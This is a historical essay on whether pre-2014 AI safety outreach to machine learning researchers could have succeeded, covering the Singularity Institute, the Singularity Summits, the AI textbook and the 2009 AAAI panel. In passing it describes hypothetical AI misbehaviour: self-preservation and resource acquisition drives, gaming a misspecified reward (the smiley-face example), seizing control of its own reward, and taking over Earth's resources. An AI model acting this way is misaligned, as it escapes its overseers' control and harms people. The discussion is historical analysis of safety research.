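# Could AI safety outreach to machine learning researchers have succeeded before 2014?

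## The claim, the reply and the state of machine learning before 2014

AI safety is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want and stay under human control, including future systems that may be more capable than people. Much of the field grew out of worry about AI risk, the possibility that such systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Between 2000 and 2013 only a few dozen people worked on AI risk. This early AI risk community gathered around the Singularity Institute in California (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, and the website LessWrong. Few of them had much contact with machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn their behaviour from data or reward instead of having a programmer write it. ML later produced nearly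 all the AI that people now use and worry about.

Critics say the cause lost years of talent because of this distance. They argue mostly that talent compounds. A professor who takes up a problem trains doctoral students, some of whom become professors with students of their own, and each generation takes five or six years. An ML professor who took an interest in safety in 2008 could have had academic grandchildren by 2020. Deep learning has since made most techniques of the 2000s obsolete, so the papers might be worthless today, but the researchers would still be around. On this view, a head start on safety research would have been worth having almost regardless of what anyone did with it.

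The complaint about insularity is common inside the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts what mistakes the movement had made. They reached no consensus, but the most common themes included too much theoretical argument, too much insularity, and weird or extreme views that put people off. The longer write-up, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, reports that nine of the experts raised the overreliance on theory. One commenter there pointed out that the interviews show how many people raised a problem, but not what the others thought of it. The interviews are also about the movement in general, so they don't establish that anyone missed a real opportunity in 2008.

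Outreach before 2014 could have succeeded only if ML researchers were persuadable. Critics think the field missed an opportunity for ML-style outreach, which would have presented AI safety to ML researchers in their own terms, with defined problems, experiments or theorems, and papers at their conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* thinks AI safety's insularity was a reaction to two decades in which the scientific establishment ignored the field.

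That is partly right, but it can't be the full explanation. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing at ML conferences. According to Transformer, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write ML papers, and were too busy. People who had tried and been rejected would have given different reasons.

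Defenders of the early community have two replies. The first is that there was nothing to work on. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who defended MIRI's approach in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, said that the field had no highly capable general-purpose models on which to run experiments. Defenders argue that without such models, safety work could be neither publishable nor legible. Publishable work can pass review at a mainstream AI or ML venue on technical merit, whatever its motive. A legible problem is one that an ML researcher recognises as a real problem about systems that exist or soon will. A commenter objected that some experiments, such as finding ways to beat strong Go-playing programs, were possible well before safety researchers turned to them around 2021. But that example dates back only to 2017. Whether the reply holds for the years before 2014 depends on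 whether safety research needs highly capable general systems, or whether a small learning program that misbehaves in a toy world would have been enough.

The other reply is that outreach could have made things worse. Talking about powerful AI could draw talent and money into capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. The chance that this leads to powerful AI being built sooner is called acceleration risk. People were already concerned about this at the time. When Holden Karnofsky (2011) of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the Singularity Institute, its staff said that publishing knowledge of general use for building AI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky doubted it, and suggested that they prove themselves by publishing in "benign areas" such as speech recognition and language translation. Google researchers later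 designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation. Karnofsky's suggestion was reasonable in 2011, but the transformer's origin in translation research shows how hard it was to tell which work was harmless.

A real case also supports the acceleration reply. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* traces early funding of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who both also donated to the Singularity Institute.

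The two replies are compatible, because ML researchers who could not make sense of the whole idea could easily have taken away only the exciting half, that powerful AI is possible and may come soon. That half is easy to grasp, flattering to anyone who works on AI, and attractive to investors. Explaining why such AI will be hard to control takes longer, and in 2008 there was no demonstration to support the argument.

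### The early AI risk community

In 2009 Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, went to stay for a few months with the people who worried about AI. She counted about twenty of them in the South Bay, near San Francisco, with many more commenting on the relevant blogs.

The Singularity Institute was the largest employer among them in California, but it was tiny. In early 2011, according to figures its staff gave Karnofsky, it had four full-time employees, including its chief operating officer, on salaries of $36,000 to $80,000 a year. It also housed and fed a changing group of fellows and paid a few of them $1,500 a month. It spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. It had depended on a few rich people in earlier years too. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings,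 lists three donors who gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. It also records a theft of $118,803 in 2009, a serious loss for an organisation whose assets would not have covered a year of spending.

Many more people followed the subject than were paid to work on it. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports that the institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people and national press coverage. But paid work on the problem stayed small to the end of the period. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, FHI and MIRI still did almost all of it in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million a year.

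Hardly any of these people came from ML. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning in 2013, claims to be the second person ever to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction. As far as Krueger knows, the first was Owain Evans, a couple of years earlier. Krueger used to think nobody had come before, so the count may be wrong again, but even if it is off by five or ten, few people could have done the outreach. ML-style outreach needs somebody who can write an ML paper, and in 2008 the community would have had to find or train such people first, on a budget that paid for four salaries.

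### Machine learning from 2000 to 2013

Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning in which people give a system many examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them. The system adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and its builders then test it on examples it has not seen.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies right answers. The system acts, sees what happens, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn it more reward.

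Reward is a number that the designer's program gives the system based on how well it is doing, such as the score in a video game. It is a proxy for what the designer wants, and where the two differ, the system learns to increase the reward.

A good deal of later safety research developed from that last point, which applies to small programs as much as to large ones. In the 2000s, however, most of the field's attention went to statistical methods rather than reinforcement learning. Popular methods included support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as a web of variables linked by probabilities.

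Neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units and learn the strengths of the connections, were popular in the early 1990s and then fell out of favour. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main ML conferences, pointed out that having the term "neural networks" in a paper's title was associated with rejection, while support vector machines and Bayesian networks were associated with acceptance.

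Simard and colleagues' own results make this look odd. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, their neural network had an error rate of 0.4%, the lowest reported rate they knew of. The best support vector machine in their comparison had an error rate of 0.6%. Their network was fairly plain, and they used the simple trick of stretching and warping the training images to make more of them. They blamed the slowdown in neural network research on a belief that training the networks took "arcane black magic".

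The belief persisted after the paper appeared. In the summer of 2009 Krueger, then an undergraduate on a neuroscience programme in Houston, heard a professor give a five-minute introduction to deep learning (neural networks with many layers). According to *Diary of a Doomer*, the lecture ended with the conventional wisdom that "they don't work". The ML in Krueger's college courses seemed to be "glorified statistics", and Krueger concluded that nobody in AI had any idea how to build real AI. Krueger already believed AI would matter enormously. A working ML researcher without that belief had even less reason to connect a better digit classifier with the fate of humanity.

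The history of neural networks offers support for both sides. If good results on a standard test could not get neural networks a fair hearing, a newcomer with an unfamiliar worry and no results would have had a hard time. But a small group of researchers kept working on neural networks through those years and eventually led the field, which shows that an unpopular topic could survive within it.

Reviewers' expectations were fairly clear. In its 2013 notes for authors, NeurIPS warned that labelling a paper as theory would not necessarily improve its chances if it proposed a new algorithm without testing it. Most of what the early AI risk community wrote contained neither experiments nor theorems about learning systems.

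The field changed in 2012 and 2013. Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. In 2013 DeepMind showed a system that combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. This single program, without game-specific rules, learned to play several Atari video games from the screen pixels, with the score as its reward. Someone who wanted to explain to an ML researcher how an AI might pursue the wrong goal now had a far better example than anything available five years earlier.

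Even so, people took time to recognize the change. Krueger watched Hinton's online course in late 2012 and, in an afternoon, went from expecting human-level AI in a century or more to expecting it in a couple of decades. *Diary of a Doomer* describes deep learning at that point as "still a fringe topic" with a handful of research groups.

### Three dates at which outreach could have begun

Outreach before 2014 could have started around 2000, around 2008 or in late 2012. The case for it is different for each date, so the question needs more than one answer.

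Around 2000 there was no warning to deliver. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out how to create smarter-than-human intelligence by building an AI that improves itself, with a target date of 2010 and a preference for 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute that same year and became the best-known voice on AI risk only after he changed his mind. If ML researchers had accepted his message in 2000, they would have tried to build such an AI faster.

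By 2008 the warning existed, along with a small organisation, a yearly conference and an institute at Oxford. Machine learning was a mature statistical discipline with thousands of researchers, but neural networks were still out of favour, and Yudkowsky was strongly critical of them too. Anyone doing outreach then would have had to argue from the learning systems of the day or from theory. The critics' argument depends most on this date, because outreach would have had a long head start and people to do it.

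Starting outreach earlier could have gained more time, but there would have been less evidence to show anyone. The evidence was much better in late 2012. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counts more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, up from essentially two in 2014. If the field really got going in 2015, a start in 2000 would have gained fifteen years, a start in 2008 seven, and a start in late 2012 two or three. Those are upper limits, since they assume that the outreach worked at once.

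### What would count as success

People who disagree about early outreach often have different results in mind. It helps to split success into steps that leave different traces:

1. ML researchers listen. They take a meeting, answer a letter or come to a talk, and can afterwards describe the concern correctly.
2. Some of them change their work. They start a project, take on a student or move some of their own hours to the problem.
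3. Papers get through review at mainstream venues.
4. Others join without being asked, because they read the papers and see something worth doing.

The first step, getting researchers to listen, requires little commitment from them and is easily mistaken for the later steps. Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute in 2011 that many impressive people had a loose connection with it, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission. A famous professor's appearance there shows at most a willingness to listen, and may show only that the professor was available.

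The third step can also happen without the first two. A researcher who isn't thinking about AI risk may still publish a paper on how a learning system goes wrong. Such a paper would show that the topic was publishable, which counts against the claim that there was nothing to work on. But it would not show that anyone from the early AI risk community could have persuaded the researcher to care about AI risk.

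The compounding argument depends on the fourth step, when strangers start turning up unprompted. Until then, growth depends on field-building, the deliberate work of growing a field through workshops, grants, fellowships and courses, and it stops when the organisers run out of money or energy. After that, the field sustains itself without relying on one small group of people or funders. AI safety now attracts many strangers, but it still depends heavily on a small group of donors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

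## What the Singularity Institute tried between 2000 and 2012

The Singularity Institute tried to reach outsiders, and it did reach some AI researchers. It ran the Singularity Summit, its staff presented papers at small conferences and wrote introductions to their ideas, and the leading AI textbook included some of those ideas. Very little of this gave ML researchers anything to work on.

### The Singularity Summits

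The institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the summit typically had about 25 speakers over two days and an audience that included scientists, entrepreneurs and academics.

The programme was as mixed as the audience. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a 2006 talk on AI and existential risk by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI. Yudkowsky spoke that year about the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass human intelligence. The other 2006 speakers included the novelist Cory Doctorow, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, and Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford roboticist who worked on self-driving cars.

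In 2009, three years before AlexNet, the speakers included Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the world's leading neural network researchers. His laboratory in Switzerland was one of the few places still getting good results from neural networks. In its press release, the Singularity Institute (2009) announced that he would discuss "the mathematical essence of beauty and creativity". Schmidhuber also had views on how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky later listed him among the AI researchers who each found a different solution obvious. Schmidhuber's was an AI that values a certain kind of complexity in what it perceives.

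A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) found the first day's talks "rather dry and technical", too short for more than an overview yet too detailed for the audience to absorb. The format didn't suit researchers either, since they would have needed more detail and time to argue about it.

RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012) listed Thrun as a speaker again, along with Peter Norvig of Google and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Other speakers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, and the advertised topics ranged from robotics to regenerative medicine. All three AI researchers would have been worth persuading, but the event was meant to raise public awareness.

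The Summits mostly brought the institute money and friends. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that the events made a small profit. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in late 2011, later defended the Summit by naming two people it had brought in, a donor who joined the board and the philosopher David Chalmers. A meeting at the 2010 Summit also led to early funding for DeepMind. Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell (2010), called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, and urged readers to join him at that year's Summit. He later directed far more money to AI safety than the institute ever had. These were good results for a conference that covered its costs, but apart from DeepMind's founders, who already wanted to build powerful AI, none of these people worked in ML.

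### Papers for small audiences

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Few mainstream researchers used the term in the 2000s, and those who did started a small conference series in 2008. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave what became its best-known safety paper that year. He argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, since both would help it achieve that goal. He had given a related paper at the 2007 Summit. The 2008 paper made its argument without an experiment, which suited the AGI conference but would have made it hard to get past ML reviewers.

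The institute's own people went to similar venues. In 2009 they gave papers on AI forecasting and arms control at a European conference on computing and philosophy. In early 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky would attend that year's AGI conference at Google to make connections for a future team. They said a research fellow was trying to get a paper or two accepted there, and two others were trying to publish the group's ideas wherever in academia they might fit. Karnofsky replied that the existing publications were in philosophy and that he doubted their relevance.

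At least one convert in this circle, Moshe Looks, led AGI development at Google. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Looks as having told AI developers at a conference in Oxford that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". By 2012 Muehlhauser counted Looks as a supporter. This is the best evidence from the period that the institute could win over a working AI developer, though Looks, unlike most ML researchers, already took AGI seriously.

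The institute also wrote for newcomers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the institute published itself, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) set out the case in a few pages. "We are too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves", they wrote, and they hoped to start programmes that others would take up. They wanted theoretical computer scientists to study programs that rewrite themselves while keeping the same goals, neuroscientists to study emulating human brains, and researchers with tools from economics and game theory to model the risks. They proposed no task for ML researchers, and mentioned machine learning only as one of several reasons why powerful AI might come sooner than past failures suggested.

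This is odd, because the same paper describes an ML problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that human values are too complicated to write down, so an AI might have to learn them by watching people and asking questions. Some ML researchers were already working on a simple version of this, programs that infer people's goals from their behavior. One more paragraph would have been enough to point those researchers to the problem. The paper even contains the critics' main argument, since it recommends work "whose benefits will compound over time".

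Yudkowsky had an early exchange with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who thought in terms of learning systems. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that a superintelligent machine should use reinforcement learning, with human happiness as its reward. In a draft of his 2008 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and whether a superintelligence built on it would fill the galaxy with such pictures.

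In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one kind of neural network. He also argued that an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Hibbard was right about the terminology, but the second objection misses the danger. An AI that can tell the difference may still make smiley faces if its reward counts them. The narrower question was whether a trained network would accept strange images as faces. Somebody could have answered it in 2006 with a small network and a few weeks' work, and the result would have made a decent paper. Instead the two men argued on web pages and a mailing list, where Yudkowsky remarked that criticising an AI researcher's ideas about safety was typically "an awkward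 issue".

In 2012, Hibbard published a correction to the 2001 article, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) Hibbard listed both the University of Wisconsin and MIRI as affiliations. Persuading this one academic, who already believed in superintelligence, had taken most of a decade.

### Three and a half pages in the standard textbook

Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. About 1,200 universities used the textbook. The third edition, published in 2010, has a section on the ethics and risks of AI, which MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes at length. Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two to each of five risks, such as unemployment and loss of accountability, and then three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

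They described three ways for an AI system to be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening.
- Its designers may give it the wrong goal. A system told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- Its learning may turn it into something its designers never intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious.

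They credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. They cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start and expect their designs to be flawed, and Omohundro for the idea that even a chess program could become a risk to society. They also repeated the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build computers. They concluded that if you give a program "the capability to learn and alter itself, you need safeguards".

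Russell and Norvig summarized Yudkowsky loosely. They described the challenge as one of "mechanism design" with "checks and balances", and at least one reader on LessWrong doubted that Yudkowsky had argued this. Still, their summary reached far more future AI researchers than anything else the institute was involved in, and it appeared in a book those researchers trusted. Muehlhauser later called it more impressive than any celebrity endorsement. He pointed out that Russell and Norvig had discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro while ignoring the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics.

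It is less clear how much credit the institute deserves. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the first edition of his textbook with Norvig, published in 1995, five years before the institute was founded, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell and Norvig had raised the question on their own, and the early community later gave them some arguments to cite. Russell also writes that by 2010 the people worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers".

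A student convinced by those pages in 2010 had no obvious next step. Russell followed up three years later by organising a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, one of the main general AI conferences. According to MIRI, the speakers included Thrun and Anders Sandberg of FHI.

### Why the institute did not court ML researchers

Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to lead to real AI any time soon, and he had no more faith in AI built from hand-written logic. He wrote in 2008 that neural networks too had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, and complained that people still sold them as a revolutionary idea. His readers still argue about whether he was attacking the technology or only its marketing. He acknowledged that the 30 years proved nothing by themselves and that the standard way of training networks worked well on many practical problems, but the post gave readers little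 reason to work on neural networks.

Most ML researchers shared his doubts at the time, so it's hard to hold them against him in particular.

His better objection was that nobody could see how a neural network reached its decisions. In the 2008 chapter he called neural networks "opaque" and said the people who had spent decades improving them weren't thinking about long-term safety. This has held up well, but it is also a reason to talk to those people. If researchers who never think about safety are improving a technology through decades of small adjustments, getting a few of them to think about safety is one of the more obvious things to try.

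The institute concluded instead that it should look for a different kind of AI, one whose safety people could prove. Yudkowsky and colleagues drew an analogy with chess programs. Nobody can prove that a chess program will beat a particular opponent, but someone who reads its code can check that it is searching for winning positions and not losing ones. In the same way, they hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do without guaranteeing that it would succeed. They thought the guarantee had to be very strong, because an AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its own code, and not one could be allowed to cause a catastrophe. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that at least one of a million changes would do so is about 63%. ML mostly offered tests showing that a system works 99.9% of the time, which are far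 too weak to provide such a guarantee.

The preference for proof makes sense if you accept the picture of an AI rewriting itself a million times. An ML researcher in 2010 would have had no reason to accept that picture, since no learning program did anything like it. The institute kept to its proof-based approach into 2013. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, Muehlhauser described reaching out to technical people who might come to workshops. One product of those workshops was a theory of "probabilistic metamathematics". Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that he needed to write up a set of open problems as quickly as possible. Muehlhauser had made a list in 2012, but someone who asked in 2008 what to work on would have had to join the discussion to find out.

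Another factor was the risk of accelerating AGI development, which the staff had raised with Karnofsky. But the institute had earlier funded some AGI research by Ben Goertzel, an organiser of the AGI conferences, which was inconsistent with that concern. The institute's plan to build a safe AI itself, before anyone else built an unsafe one, probably mattered more. An organisation with that plan sees AI researchers elsewhere as competitors or possible recruits, and has little reason to help them do safety research where they are.

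The institute also lacked the standing to approach professors as an equal. One LessWrong reader told it that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had said in a Summit talk that most of what you need to know to build a safe AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. The same reader pointed out that, if so, AI researchers should be able to recognise good work by the institute, and they weren't recognising any.

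The institute's tone can't have helped either. In the same 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that people who put off safety theory because AI was 30 years away had "moldy jello in their skulls", and a great many ML researchers thought AI was at least that far away.

### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's answer

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Much of it concerns the safety of various AI designs, but he also criticised how the institute dealt with experts. The institute seemed to him to put a lower priority on engaging people who disagreed with it than on engaging people who were naturally drawn to it. Its staff spent their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and were not "engaging the sort of people most likely to be crucial for building AGI".

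Karnofsky also thought that when outsiders weren't persuaded, the institute's supporters tended to conclude that the outsiders were less rational. In his view, they should have sharpened or re-examined their own arguments instead. He could find no public statement supporting the institute's specific views even from its famous backers Thiel and Kurzweil, and he gathered from their Summit talks that they disagreed.

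Karnofsky, though, wanted the institute to engage with experts partly because he expected them to find mistakes. He wasn't asking it to take its message to ML conferences. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its central idea would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. If he was right, successful outreach would have changed the institute at least as much as it changed ML.

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser conceded to Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer in clear writing. He said that, as far as he knew, the institute "hasn't tried very hard to get" endorsements. When he became director and telephoned its advisers, most of them told him that "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before". He was talking about how to run a charity, but an organisation that hadn't consulted its own advisers was unlikely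 to be contacting ML professors.

He defended how the staff had spent their time. He said a team to work on safe AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until recently the institute had had neither, so it had built a movement first. Yudkowsky's own answer was mostly about AI design, but it included an example of successful engagement. He wrote that Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, had realized after talks with the institute that such an agent would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. A LessWrong commenter later reported that Hutter denied ever saying so.

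### What so few people could have done

The institute had four employees, and its defenders can fairly ask how much anyone should have expected from them. If one of them had spent a year learning to write ML papers, that person would have had no time for theory or fundraising, and the papers might have been bad. Hiring someone who already knew how would have been expensive. A LessWrong commenter argued some years later that the people in ML and statistics who could help most were worth too much to industry for a charity to afford them. Google reportedly paid more than $500 million for DeepMind in 2014.

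But that was the price after deep learning had started to work. In 2008 companies weren't yet bidding for neural network researchers, and doctoral students have never been expensive. The institute's fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. If a doctoral student cost $60,000 a year with tuition and overheads, the same money would have supported three. The money stolen from the institute in 2009 would have supported one student for about two years. Some fellows already received a stipend and board worth roughly what a graduate student lived on.

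Money was not the main obstacle either, at least by 2011. When Karnofsky asked whether more funding would let the institute expand, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it. The few million dollars Muehlhauser mentioned was for a team to build a safe AI, and getting a professor interested would have cost much less.

Finding a professor was the hard part, because a student needs a supervisor who will accept the topic, and money alone doesn't produce one. Russell was probably the most promising candidate. His textbook already discussed Yudkowsky's work, and he taught in Berkeley, where the institute had rented flats for its visiting fellows. It's unclear whether he would have taken a student on AI safety in 2010, but asking would have taken little effort. The institute could also have told its followers to apply for doctorates in ML, where universities usually pay the students. Someone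 who started in 2008 would have finished around 2013, just as the field began to grow quickly. Some would have moved into ordinary ML work and perhaps sped it up a little, which would have worried the institute.

It would be unfair to blame the institute for failing to foresee deep learning, but its staff could have seen at the time that they had good reason to keep at least one person in touch with the largest group of researchers building AI. They were uncertain about where AI would come from, and had written in 2010 that nobody could rule out unforeseen advances, naming better learning algorithms and enormous datasets among the reasons. With the staff and money it had, the institute might have managed to win over one professor and two or three students by 2012, which is not a research field but is more than it had. Since it hardly approached ML researchers, nobody can tell from its experience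 how they would have responded.

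## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider where AI was heading in the long run and whether people might lose control of it. The group included no one from the institute. Its answer is some of the best evidence of how senior researchers saw AI risk before deep learning took off.

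### The panel and its task

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs, and several were among the best-known people in ML. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon had written a standard ML textbook. Andrew Ng of Stanford later helped start Google's deep learning team. Tom Dietterich taught at Oregon State, and David McAllester ran a computer science institute in Chicago. Thrun, who had spoken at the 2006 Summit, was also a member.

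Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI. Wallach and Allen (2009) wrote in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from their field, machine ethics, had attended either.

The panel's task was close to what the early AI risk community would have wanted. AAAI asked it to consider when and how AI might succeed, including the prospect of it surpassing human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about losing control of it. AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the writings of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. It also asked whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies to limit what autonomous systems could do.

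Horvitz's own reasons had more to do with public opinion. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that AI researchers would eventually have to make some statement, because so many technologists and worried people were talking about intelligent machines. He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven. The chairs named one futurist in their report, Kurzweil, who had helped found the Singularity Summit. They didn't mention Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom.

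The panel split into three subgroups. McAllester's considered the pace of progress and concerns about loss of control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led one on nearer-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led one that covered ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, most of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In July the panel briefed other researchers in a one-hour session at IJCAI. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists six speakers besides the chairs, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester.

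### The interim report

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the findings that August. Its best-known passage concerns McAllester's subgroup, which had reviewed earlier writing about the intelligence explosion. The panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and turn people's attention to shorter-term problems they could act on.

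Horvitz and Selman never explained why scientists felt comfortable. They came closest when they remarked that progress in AI had been gradual and that researchers themselves found it somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to think the danger is far off, but not that a very capable system would be easy to control, and they offered no argument on that point.

The panel's report records this scepticism, but directly afterwards it says the panelists shared a sense that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program means checking, ideally by proof, that it will stay within stated limits in every situation, not only in those that have been tested. The group as a whole held this view, which didn't depend on believing in an intelligence explosion.

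Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of self-accelerating systems. They expected technical work on this to clarify how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. The request was reasonable, because people had used the term since 1965 without agreeing on how fast the process would have to be or whether it needed a single machine that rewrites itself. According to The New York Times, the panelists discounted the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, but neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro had argued that.

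Tambe's subgroup, on nearer-term problems, was far less cautious. It recommended research on privacy, on passing control between people and machines, and on learning systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build malware that learns about its victims and acts in secret. The chairs knew of no such case, but they reported a shared sense that it would be wise to invest in defences before there was evidence of any.

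The researchers on the panel were prepared to work on criminal AI before it existed, even though defenders of the early community argue that ML researchers would not have worked on dangers from future systems. Malware was already a familiar problem, however, and malware that learns is easy to picture as the next version of it. Loss of control had no similar precursor, or at least nobody had shown the panel one.

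### Why AI was not like recombinant DNA

Horvitz and Selman admitted that the panel chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. Another reason was that molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman liked that example of scientists taking responsibility for their work, and they hoped to write a report as crisp as the biologists' had been.

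The panelists thought their situation was otherwise unlike that of the biologists. The biologists had needed to act urgently because they had recently learned to modify genes and had paused some of their own experiments over the possible hazards, whereas AI researchers had made no comparable advance and had not paused any work. Some panelists thought that any urgency came from non-experts, stirred up by Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

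In later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman added that the DNA experiments had posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and that physical containment had largely addressed it. He thought AI would be harder to contain, because although researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed much of the same technology as the drones.

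More important for outreach, the biologists had raised the alarm about their own work, while the warnings about AI came from outside the field, and Selman recalled that the panel found them too alarmist. Outreach in 2009 could not have pointed to a dangerous experiment for AI researchers to stop, but it might have persuaded one of them to voice concern, and the others would have found a colleague harder to dismiss than a futurist.

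Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public early, before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. The panel also wanted early engagement, but mainly to reassure the public.

### Dissent inside the panel

McAllester had chaired the subgroup that proposed reassuring people, but he did not share its confidence. When a member of the early AI risk community emailed to ask whether the panel had made any progress in explaining its reasons, he replied that many people had supported the wording. But he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen".

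McAllester used "chain reaction" to mean a computer that turns itself into a better one, which then does the same. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, talked to him and reported in *The Singularity* (2009) that he expected people to be able to converse easily with computers first, and to notice this when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. His prediction about conversation has since come true. McAllester thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and was certain to come eventually. Fortnow thought it would never come, because people think in ways that computers never can.

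McAllester later told The New Yorker (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015) that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that the next fifty years would be safe, and that doing so felt "like hubris".

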